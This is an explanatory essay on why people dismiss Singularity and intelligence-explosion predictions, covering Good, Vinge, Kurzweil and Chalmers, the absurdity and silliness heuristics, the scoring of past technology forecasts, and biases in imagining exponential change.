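# Why people dismiss Singularity scenarios without considering them

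## What is being dismissed, and what counts as dismissal

The Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Since the 1960s, a statistician, a novelist, an inventor and a philosopher, among others, have argued for some version of it. Many people who hear the prediction group it with flying saucers and the Second Coming and dismiss it without considering the arguments. Others work through the arguments and decide that they fail. Both groups may say "that won't happen", so telling them apart takes some care, and it helps to know first what the arguments are.

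### Versions of the idea

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism for Singularity scenarios in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any process in which AI systems improve AI systems, with each round making the next faster or larger. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

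Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was more interested in how the explosion would affect forecasting. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point "where our models must be discarded". Similarly, anyone who could predict exactly where a much stronger chess player will move could play at that level. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If it never arrived, he wrote, hardware progress would level off because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design work, and the world would have very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up".

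The most widely read Singularity scenario is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), a book chapter, he defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this on a "law of accelerating returns", under which each generation of tools helps people build the next, so progress speeds up. Kurzweil estimates that the pace doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

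These are different claims. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that their modest forms support one another while their strong forms conflict. If technology follows Kurzweil's smooth curve out to 2099, people can predict it, which contradicts Vinge. That curve would break if machines took over the research and the pace jumped. A critic who refutes Kurzweil's graphs has therefore not yet addressed Good's mechanism. The science journalist John Horgan had a conversation with Yudkowsky in 2008 that went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil, as he recalls in the introduction to a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Yudkowsky told him he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had picked up too many incompatible meanings.

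Recent writers tend to be more specific about the mechanism. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better AI software alone, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs AI-driven improvement in chip production as well.

### The argument in steps

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, put the case in a form that a reader can check line by line. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. In slightly simplified wording, the argument goes:

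1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, which is slower than most advocates claim. Every line is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty.

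Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Some philosophers, including John Searle, reply that a perfect imitation of a brain might still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. He takes more seriously the possibility that the brain depends on something nonphysical that no one could emulate. He thinks the evidence for that is thin but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

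Premise 2 depends on whether the method that first creates AI can easily be improved, and some methods can't. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that better sex doesn't make smarter babies. Emulating a brain more accurately also eventually stops helping. A learning algorithm looks more promising, because programmers can usually improve one.

The argument depends most on premise 3, and in particular on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, a 10 percent gain might lead to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Yudkowsky described the same issue to Horgan using a single number, k. If an improvement of size δ makes possible a further improvement of size kδ, the total after many rounds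 is δ(1 + k + k² + …). When k stays above 1, the sum grows without limit and there is an explosion. When k is below 1, the sum settles at δ/(1 − k) and the process fizzles. In Chalmers's example k is one half, so an endless series of improvements adds only about 20 percent, or slightly more with compounding.

Considering the argument, then, means forming a view on whether engineers could copy or match the brain, whether the first successful method will be improvable, and what k is and how long it holds. These questions are fairly definite, and a person can consider them briefly or at length. Chalmers's own answers in 2010 were moderate. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

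Chalmers was also struck by how few academics had engaged with the idea. Good was eminent, yet his paper attracted little notice, and the discussion moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. Chalmers tentatively suggests, without survey evidence, that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" may have put scholars off. The response to his own article fits that explanation reasonably well. Two years after it appeared, Chalmers (2012) replied in a follow-up, *The singularity*, to 26 contributions to a symposium on it. The journal had solicited commentaries, so the number is poor evidence of spontaneous interest, but it does show that scholars could find plenty to say once someone had laid the argument out in premises and asked them to respond.

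### Dismissal and considered rejection

Dismissing a claim means setting it aside before examining the argument for it. Someone who examines the argument and then judges the claim false or unlikely has made a considered rejection.

Yudkowsky caricatures dismissal as someone reading a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity, taking in none of the theses above, and concluding that a bunch of crazy nerds have founded a geek religion. He is an advocate making fun of his critics, so the caricature is not evidence of how often this happens. It does illustrate what counts as dismissal, because the reader's verdict doesn't depend on anything Good or Vinge argued.

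The science writer Adam Becker considers Kurzweil's claims before rejecting them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) admits that he is tempted to dismiss the claims as too outlandish, but he explains them at length and then says why he thinks they are wrong. Kurzweil's list of technological milestones leaves out the railroad, the periodic table and the germ theory of disease, and Becker thinks it shows an accelerating trend mainly because people remember recent events better than distant ones. The steady doubling of transistors on a chip needed about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in 1971, which Becker sees as diminishing returns. He also doubts that anyone can say what it would mean for one computer to be twice as intelligent as another, and he quotes the philosopher David Thorstad, who denies that intelligence in any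 useful sense rises in step with computing power.

Becker may be wrong about any of this. Chalmers had tried to answer the worry about measurement by restating his argument in terms of specific self-reinforcing abilities, such as programming. But Becker's argument isn't a dismissal, because a reader can see where he and Chalmers disagree.

A probability on its own won't reveal which of the two occurred. Imagine two people who both put the chance of superintelligence this century at 2 percent. One gives premise 1 a probability of 50 percent, premise 2 a probability of 40 percent if premise 1 holds, and premise 3 a probability of 10 percent if both hold, and multiplies. The other thinks it sounds like a film and offers 2 percent as a polite way of saying no. The numbers match exactly. A better test is to ask which premise each of them doubts and what would change their mind, though even this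 is imperfect, because people are good at producing reasons for a verdict they had already reached. (The same goes for believers. Plenty of people accept the Singularity without having examined anything.)

Real cases often combine dismissal with engagement. Horgan introduces Yudkowsky as one of the smart people who believe things Horgan finds "preposterous", and says he has called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky objects that "escapist" describes believers' motives, while whether improvements to AI compound depends on facts about algorithms, which would be the same even if every believer were an escapist. But Horgan also asked Yudkowsky why his description was wrong, and printed the long answer. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, reporting on a talk by Chalmers in a piece carried by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, opens by saying that Chalmers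 reads too much science fiction, then turns to his argument. We can't tell from that order whether Pigliucci reached his view of Chalmers before he considered the argument.

### Future shock and shock levels

An older idea about why people recoil from talk of radical change is "future shock", a term the journalist Alvin Toffler coined in a 1965 magazine article and made the title of a 1970 book. In the definition that Kirkus Reviews repeats, it is the stress and disorientation people suffer from too much change in too short a time. Toffler had in mind people whose jobs, families and neighbourhoods were changing. Gioia disputes his account of the cause in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, arguing that the upheavals of the 1960s came far more from people than from machines.

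In 1999 Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase for something narrower, the jolt of merely hearing about a future technology. He sorted technologies into five "shock levels", SL0 to SL4:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The everyday technology of the time |
| SL1 | Virtual reality |
| SL2 | Medical immortality |
| SL3 | AI equal to a human |
| SL4 | The Singularity |

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, publicised the scale with a rule for finding your place on it. Your level is the one you can face with "calm acceptance", while everything lower seems boring and everything higher seems flaky. So someone at SL2 should be comfortable talking about curing ageing but uneasy talking about machines that outthink everybody.

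People misread the scale almost at once. A member of a mailing list suggested that New Age believers would score high on it. Yudkowsky (2000) replied that he had meant to measure what a person can take in stride, not their knowledge of a technology or fascination with it. He put New Agers at about SL −3 because pyramids could still impress them. A person can also take an idea in stride without believing it. A commenter on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes himself as a former Singularitarian who will happily discuss any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen, which would make him both SL4 and a sceptic.

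The scale is useful as vocabulary, but no one has validated it. Yudkowsky sketched it in an essay, without data showing that people have a stable level, that the levels come in this order for everyone, or that a person's level predicts whether they will listen to an argument. The scale also treats the reaction as one quantity, a capacity for shock, when a listener may have several separate reasons to stop listening.

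### Where a listener can drop the claim

Suppose a man's sister-in-law tells him over dinner that AI systems may soon be designing their own successors, and that nobody knows what happens after that. He may drop the subject because it sounds like science fiction. If he does consider it, he may be unable to picture it, or may picture only the present with better phones. If he can picture it, he still has to weigh how likely it is, and if the chance seems small he may treat it as zero. He also has a mortgage and a daughter choosing a degree, so the claim would be unsettling to believe. And he may worry about what the others at the table will think of him if he looks interested.

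*Screening* here means the quick judgement of whether a claim deserves any examination. Any of these five things can settle it. Their order here is for sorting the evidence; nobody has shown that people work through them in sequence, and several can act at once. When Horgan calls the idea an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, he is objecting partly to how it sounds and partly to what it is associated with. Chalmers blames a "speculative flavor" for putting scholars off, but he doesn't say whether they thought speculative claims were usually false or feared what colleagues would say.

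Kurzweil attributes dismissal mostly to a failure to picture accelerating change. But he adds that it took him forty years to see what was in front of him, and he still isn't entirely comfortable with all of its consequences.

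## Judging a prediction by how absurd it sounds

If a man's sister-in-law says over dinner that machines will design their own successors, he can dismiss the claim fastest by judging that it sounds like nonsense. He only has to notice that it is unlike anything he has seen happen, without picturing the scenario or estimating its probability.

### Resemblance as a guide to probability

People often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Psychologists call this mental shortcut the representativeness heuristic. Like other heuristics, it is usually right but fails in predictable cases. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in the 1970s, gave the example of a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail. People tend to guess that he is a librarian rather than a farmer because he fits their idea of a librarian, and they forget that there are many more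 farmers.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, suggested that the same shortcut also works in reverse, so that the less an event resembles what normally happens, the less probable it seems. He called this the absurdity heuristic, and his examples of events that trigger it are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, machines thinking and dead people coming back to life. Horgan also paired thinking machines with resurrection when he introduced Yudkowsky alongside the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. A thinking machine can feel as silly as an egg unscrambling itself, but physics gives a very good reason to expect that eggs will stay scrambled, and nobody has a comparable reason to believe that machines can't think.

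Yudkowsky also suspects that people react more strongly when an absurdity threatens a plan or suggests cheating. If a friend says he saw a little blue man in the street, you may just laugh. If he says a little blue man will bring you a pot of gold once you hand over your wallet, you will probably get angry. Yudkowsky thinks this may be why people so vehemently call forecasts of future technology absurd. He reports no experiments to support any of this, and he leaves open whether the absurdity heuristic is the representativeness heuristic in reverse or a separate mental process.

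This heuristic usually works, since most things that seem absurd don't happen. Yudkowsky describes three situations in which it becomes a bias.

In the first case, you know the underlying law and should trust it over your impression. Unsupported objects fall, so a rising object seems absurd. But a cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms and a cubic metre of helium less than 0.2, so a balloon holding a cubic metre of helium will rise if its skin and string weigh less than the difference. Anyone who can do that calculation doesn't need the rule that things fall. People may still find it hard to trust the calculation until they see the balloon go up.

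The second situation is more general. Here you have abstract information of some other kind, such as a set of studies, and ignore it because the conclusion sounds wrong. Yudkowsky's example is research that he takes to show that extra spending on medicine, at the margin, does nothing for health. Many people can't accept this because medicine cures. (One can also reject it for better reasons, such as doubts about the studies, and then absurdity isn't to blame.)

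In the third class, the heuristic cannot work because the surface features of the world are changing too quickly. Yudkowsky puts the future in this class, at least over intervals of fifty years, but he doesn't conclude that anything can happen. Many twentieth-century events would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth century, yet as far as he knows none violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. One reader objected that nuclear reactions violate the 1850 version of the law, and that physicists preserved the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

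The third case applies fairly directly to Singularity scenarios. The first doesn't help their advocates much. Whether improvements to AI compound or die out depends on a number, k, and nobody has a theory of intelligence from which to calculate k the way one can calculate the lift on a balloon.

### The de Forest trial

Yudkowsky's historical example of the first case is the American radio inventor Lee de Forest, who stood trial for fraud in 1913. De Forest had told newspapers that people would be able to send a human voice across the Atlantic before many years. According to the accusation Yudkowsky quotes, such "absurd and deliberately misleading" statements had persuaded the public to buy stock in the Radio Telephone Company. The jury acquitted de Forest, and by 1919 Marconi engineers had sent speech from Ireland to Nova Scotia. Levine (1964), in *Electronics Pioneer Lee De Forest*, also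 describes an angry prosecutor calling de Forest a charlatan with a worthless device to sell. The device was the Audion, the vacuum tube that paved the way for radio and television.

The case against de Forest also concerned how the company was run. The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913) reports that the prosecutor, in his opening address, said the Navy had tried the company's telephones on its ships, found them quite useless and dropped them. He also said the defendants kept telling the public that business was flourishing, and paid 12 percent dividends out of money from stock sales. The indictment made similar charges, according to the Atlanta Constitution (1912). An investor who thought transatlantic speech was possible could still have felt cheated. The trial shows that somebody called a correct forecast absurd, but it is weak evidence that de Forest was prosecuted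 because of how the forecast sounded.

### Four kinds of silliness

Absurdity is one of several surface features that put people off. Anders Sandberg, who studied future technologies at Oxford, uses the broader term "silliness heuristic" for the habit of glancing at a message and deciding "oh, that's just silly". He divides silliness into four kinds. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

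| Kind | Why the message seems silly | A listener's reaction to the Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | It is obviously false, defies common sense or lacks credible support | "Computers only do what you tell them" |
| Practical | Nothing would change for the listener if it were true | "And what am I supposed to do about it?" |
| Social | It belongs to people or ideas of low status | "My nephew's gaming friends talk like that" |
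| Political | It has few supporters, offends a sacred value or could never be acted on | "No government would ever slow AI down, so why discuss it?" |

Only the first kind bears on whether the claim is true. An exceedingly low prior probability would be a good reason to set a claim aside, but Sandberg thinks people rarely estimate one. Instead, he thinks, they match the message to a pattern, then mention the lack of experts to end the discussion. When a reader asked what the new term added, he answered that absurdity covers mainly the epistemic cases. He allowed that silliness might be several related heuristics that produce the same response.

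It can be hard to tell whether someone is dismissing a prediction as silly or arguing against it. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Newport writes that he'll worry about paddocks for a Tyrannosaurus when someone shows him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs, and that in the meantime there are "real problems to tackle". This sounds like dismissing the idea as silly and impractical, but he has just argued that the best coding models of the time were struggling to produce much beyond basic demos. Better coding models would undermine that argument, so he is engaging with the prediction.

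### How silliness spreads

Sandberg compares silliness to disgust because anything linked to a silly thing starts to look silly too, whatever its merits. His main example is the 2012 press coverage of a plan by Cambridge academics to study threats to human survival, including future technologies. The press ran one headline about a "Terminator centre" opening at the university and another about Cambridge "boffins" fearing the rise of the machines. The illustrations were always robot heads with red eyes.

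Nobody needed to be hostile for this to happen, because editors want contrast, and a staid old university studying wild threats makes a good story whether or not readers take it seriously. Editors also want a picture that everyone will recognise, and for automation gone wrong that means the Terminator, even when the researchers have explained that they mean something quite different. Other outlets then rewrite the story, and each version distorts it a little more. Readers get their idea of the subject from the result, and so do the journalists who write the next story. A reader may then associate the research with films before learning what it is about, much as people once laughed off the risk of asteroid impacts. Sandberg's account is plausible, but it rests on a handful of headlines, and he didn't measure whether a picture of a robot makes anyone less willing to read on.

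Association with fiction may also explain why some people will happily discuss AI that is less intelligent than humans, or slightly more intelligent, but call strongly superhuman AI "pseudoscience". Yudkowsky describes conversations with such people in *Science as Attire*, another 2007 essay. He thinks they are judging by genre, not by any upper limit on intelligence that they have worked out. An AI that runs a small company reminds them of an article in *Wired*, while one that far outstrips humanity reminds them of apocalyptic fiction.

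In Chalmers's terms, these people accept AI+ but balk at AI++. That is a respectable position, and one reader of the essay defended it by suggesting that human intelligence might be close to a physical limit, or that further gains might bring very poor returns. Yudkowsky disagreed with him but called the objections "right and proper", because they were based on a model of how intelligence works. He was criticising people who have no model and don't realise that they need one.

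### Does "absurd" do worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky ends his essay on absurdity with the much stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy" and people would have been better off saying "I don't know". Maximum entropy here means spreading belief evenly over the possibilities, such as 50 percent for each answer to a yes-or-no question.

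Whether he is right depends on how many absurd-sounding claims come true. We can work out how many it would take using the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading probabilities. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened receives a penalty of −log₂ p. The penalty for a confident forecast is therefore close to zero if the forecast is right and large if it is wrong.

Someone who says 50 percent pays −log₂ 0.5, which is exactly 1 point per claim, whatever happens. Suppose that "absurd" means 1 percent. Someone who calls a claim absurd pays −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 points, if it fails, and −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.64 points, if it comes true. If a fraction f of such claims come true, the average penalty is

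6.64f + 0.0145(1 − f)

The dismisser's average loss per claim equals the agnostic's loss of 1 point when f, the fraction of dismissed claims that come true, is 0.9855 / 6.63, or about 0.149. So calling claims "absurd" does worse than saying "I don't know" only if more than about 15 percent of them come true. If 5 out of 100 claims come true, the dismisser loses about 35 points and the agnostic loses 100. If 20 come true, the dismisser loses about 134.

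The threshold drops slowly as people use "absurd" to mean a lower probability. It is about 10 percent if they mean one in a thousand and about 5 percent if they mean one in a million. Someone who means zero receives an infinite penalty the first time a claim they called absurd comes true.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay defended him with a similar calculation. Suppose you give a 1 percent chance to any claim you call absurd, and one in ten of those claims turns out to be true. On that claim you lose a factor of ten in accuracy, far more than you gain on the other nine. This is correct, but it compares you with someone who gave every claim a 10 percent chance. On a logarithmic score, that well-informed forecaster loses about 4.7 points over the ten claims, the dismisser loses 6.8, and someone who says "I don't know" and gives each claim a 50 percent chance loses 10. A dismisser can therefore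 be badly overconfident and still score better than someone who offers no opinion.

It is also strange to use "50 percent" to mean "I don't know" about the future. If three futurists make incompatible predictions about how most people will travel in 2070, nobody can consistently give each prediction a 50 percent chance.

Another commenter objected that the evidence, things that looked absurd a century ago and then happened, is "a highly self-selected sample". To test the heuristic, you'd need all the predictions people made in 1900, including those since forgotten. He accepted that sounding absurd can't by itself justify giving a long-range forecast a tiny probability, but insisted that it is some evidence against the forecast. This seems right, and it leaves f as an open question about history.

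### Rutherford, Szilard and Clarke

Atomic power is the most famous prediction that sounded absurd and came true. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". The *New York Herald Tribune* ran the headline "Atom Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told", according to Today in Science History. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) went further, reporting him as saying that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

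Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London and brooded over it as he walked the city. He later recalled stopping at a red light and seeing, as it changed, how Rutherford could be wrong. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four and the four could release eight. A large enough mass would sustain a chain reaction. The arithmetic is the same as for an intelligence explosion, and reactor physicists also call the multiplying factor k. Szilard didn't know which element would work, and his first guess, beryllium, was wrong. When he proposed testing it, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. A team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction nine years after the speech.

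Rutherford may have had good reasons for calling atomic energy "moonshine", though people usually tell the story as one about an expert who couldn't see past the absurdity of a claim. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, argues that he was being perfectly reasonable. He was talking about reactions that physicists set off with a proton beam from an accelerator, and on average these took far more energy than they gave back. The post also reports the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford knew neutrons might change the picture and deliberately played down atomic energy because he dreaded what it would do in a war. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared the release of that energy before the world had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, "moonshine" wasn't Rutherford's honest opinion. The word "absurd" appears to have come from the headline writer.

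Szilard is a better example of the heuristic than Rutherford. In 1932 he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. It made a great impression on him, but he regarded it purely as fiction, so it didn't occur to him to ask whether such a thing could happen. Once he had the mechanism, the novel helped him see what it would mean, and in 1934 he tried to keep his patent secret for that reason.

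The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke tried to classify such mistakes in an essay in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), reprinted in Toffler's *The Futurists* (1972). Forecasters suffer a failure of nerve when they have all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. Clarke's examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against practical flying machines at about the time the Wright brothers were building one. Clarke attributed other mistakes, including Rutherford's, to a failure of imagination, in which forecasters don't allow for decisive facts that are still undiscovered.

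A failure of nerve is much like Yudkowsky's first case, in which the calculation is available and people flinch from it. But Clarke collected only doubters who turned out to be wrong. The undiscovered facts can also turn out to be obstacles. Someone in 1967 who refused to believe in human hibernation by 2000 would have looked just as unimaginative as Clarke's doubters, but would have been right.

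### Scoring old forecasts

Predictions that sounded absurd and failed are easy to find. Luu, a software engineer, graded the records of well-known futurists, including the architect Buckminster Fuller, who predicted that we would send people by radio. Fuller reasoned that atoms have frequencies, as radio waves do. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, which did not happen.

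Anecdotes on this side are a selected sample too, so it is better to score whole lists of forecasts. Richard Albright did this for 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by the year 2000 in a 1967 book. He asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser 2017). The panel judged about 45 percent of them accurate. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best-rated, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright's paper, reports that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, and that no other field did better than 50 percent.

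Someone who had called every forecast on the list absurd, and given each a 1 percent chance, would have lost about 3 points per forecast, three times as many as someone who said "I don't know". But much of the list can't have sounded absurd in 1967, when lasers and business computers already existed.

Luu's results support the opposite conclusion. He scored Kurzweil at 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon at 10 percent. All three are below the 15 percent threshold, so a listener who rejected all their predictions would have done better than one who stayed undecided. The economist Bryan Caplan had the best score, 100 percent, but he mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. Luu also warns that he chose Caplan from memory, which may bias the comparison. Scores also depend heavily on how predictions are graded.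 An admirer of Kurzweil had claimed 86 percent accuracy for the same list that Luu scored at 7 percent. *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, in The Wilson Quarterly, cites a generous estimate that about 80 percent of the predictions in a book Wells published in 1901 were at least partly right.

Two larger studies fall somewhere in between. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) tested 423 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found that every forecasting method beat uninformed guessing. Most of the forecasts came from sober government and industry documents, so the result provides little evidence about wild claims. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) came closer to testing absurdity by comparing Americans' predictions about technology with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to coming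 true. Forecasts that things would stay the same were about as accurate as forecasts of change, so a listener would have gained nothing by favouring the familiar prediction over the novel one. But the forecasts of change included modest improvements as well as marvels, so the comparison only partly tests whether absurd-sounding predictions are less accurate.

Measuring how often absurd-sounding claims come true would require a list of old forecasts and a record of how each one struck people when they first heard it. Muehlhauser points out that even Kahn and Wiener's list lacks such a record, because nobody polled experts in 1967 on how likely they thought the 100 innovations were. The share of absurd-sounding claims that come true could therefore be above or below 15 percent.

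## Why unfamiliar and accelerating change is hard to picture

Suppose the man at dinner doesn't find his sister-in-law's claim absurd, and tries to imagine it. He may picture a better phone and a car that drives itself, but nothing beyond that. Several findings in psychology suggest that he will then treat this difficulty as evidence that the future she describes won't happen. But almost none of these findings come from studies of technological forecasts. The experiments were about elections, diseases, cars that won't start, savings and epidemics, so applying them to the Singularity means arguing by analogy, and some of the analogies are much closer than others.

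### How ease of imagining becomes a judgement of likelihood

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it misleads people when examples come to mind for some other reason. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes a study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease actually killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors closely tracked which deaths newspapers reported.

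People can't remember examples of a future event, so they have to imagine one. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better record. Asking some students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no difference, which suggests that imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely, even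 without reasons for it.

*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) tested whether an event seems less likely when people try to imagine it and find it hard. The researchers told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to imagine, namely low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. Others were given harder ones, namely a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students in each group only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the symptoms. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to.

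A result about memory fits with this. People who had to recall twelve times they had been unassertive later rated themselves as more assertive than people who had to recall twelve times they had been assertive. They apparently took the difficulty of finding twelve examples as a sign that there weren't many. The effect went away when the experimenters gave them another explanation for the difficulty.

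So "just imagine it" may be bad advice to give someone who doubts the Singularity. In one experiment that Sherman and colleagues cite, homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television, which was fairly new at the time, were later more likely to subscribe. But they only had to picture watching more channels at home. A world in which machines do the inventing is harder to picture, as the inflamed liver was.

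Imagining an event doesn't always change people's estimates of its risk. *A Terrible Future*, a study of how people perceive the risk of terrorism, found that those who imagined future attacks didn't rate the risk higher than a control group did. The study suggests that people may already have had a vivid picture of such attacks from the news, so imagining them added nothing. If so, imagining would matter most for events people don't already have a picture of, but the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it needs to be tested separately.

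In Vinge's version of the Singularity, our models of the future stop working. If he is right, nobody should be able to picture what comes afterwards, so failing to picture it is very poor evidence that he is wrong. It isn't evidence that he is right either, since a claim can also be hard to picture because the person making it hasn't thought it through.

### The branch for everything else

A forecaster who can't picture an outcome can still allow for it by giving some probability to "something else", but people tend to give this too little. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied the problem using a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible faults into branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, usually with a last branch for all other problems. One group saw a fairly complete tree and another saw a tree with several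 branches missing. Both estimated how often the cause would fall under each branch.

People with the complete tree put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems" and another 39 percent under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, the branches missing from the shorter tree. People with the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47 percent under "all other problems", but they put about 14 percent there and divided the rest among the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. *Fault Trees* also reports that people thought a branch more important when it was split into two.

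The participants could reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes, but a person making his own forecast doesn't have that excuse. Suppose the man at dinner asks himself what his daughter's working life will be like in 2050. He thinks of an office job like his own, a job done from home, a job alongside robots and a shorter working week, and gives these a combined probability of 97 percent. That leaves 3 percent for "something unprecedented", which may be what he really believes or just the remainder.

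He could check by listing events that "something unprecedented" covers, such as AI systems designing their successors, a war that destroys the economy, or an unforeseen discovery in biology. Suppose he lists seven independent events. If each has a 1 percent chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7 percent, which is more than twice what he allowed. If each has a 10 percent chance, the probability is about 52 percent. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several events will happen.

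The exercise could also mislead the man. If splitting a branch in two makes it seem more important, then splitting "something unprecedented" into seven lurid possibilities could make him overestimate it. The Singularity is also only one of the possibilities on that branch, so an advocate who persuades him to raise the whole branch from 3 percent to 20 has shown only that he should be less confident in an ordinary future.

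People also use the past to limit how large an event they will consider. Yudkowsky quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s and suggested that they treated recent floods as an upper bound on the losses they should worry about. Similarly, someone who has lived through the arrival of the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone might assume that no technology will change life more than those did. Extending the finding from floods to technology is a guess, but it seems fairly natural.

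### Underestimating growth that multiplies

Even someone who accepts that change is speeding up may badly misjudge where it leads. People tend to underestimate how large a quantity will become when it keeps growing by the same factor, an error called exponential growth bias. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for the years 1970 to 1974, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive guess at the value for 1979. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half of that.

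People did multiply, but by too small a number. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the pattern with a simple model. If the true series multiplies by *e*ᵇ at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by α*e*^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In the pollution example b is 1, so the true factor is about 2.72. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the factor people use is about 1.22. Applying that factor to 148 for five years gives about 400.

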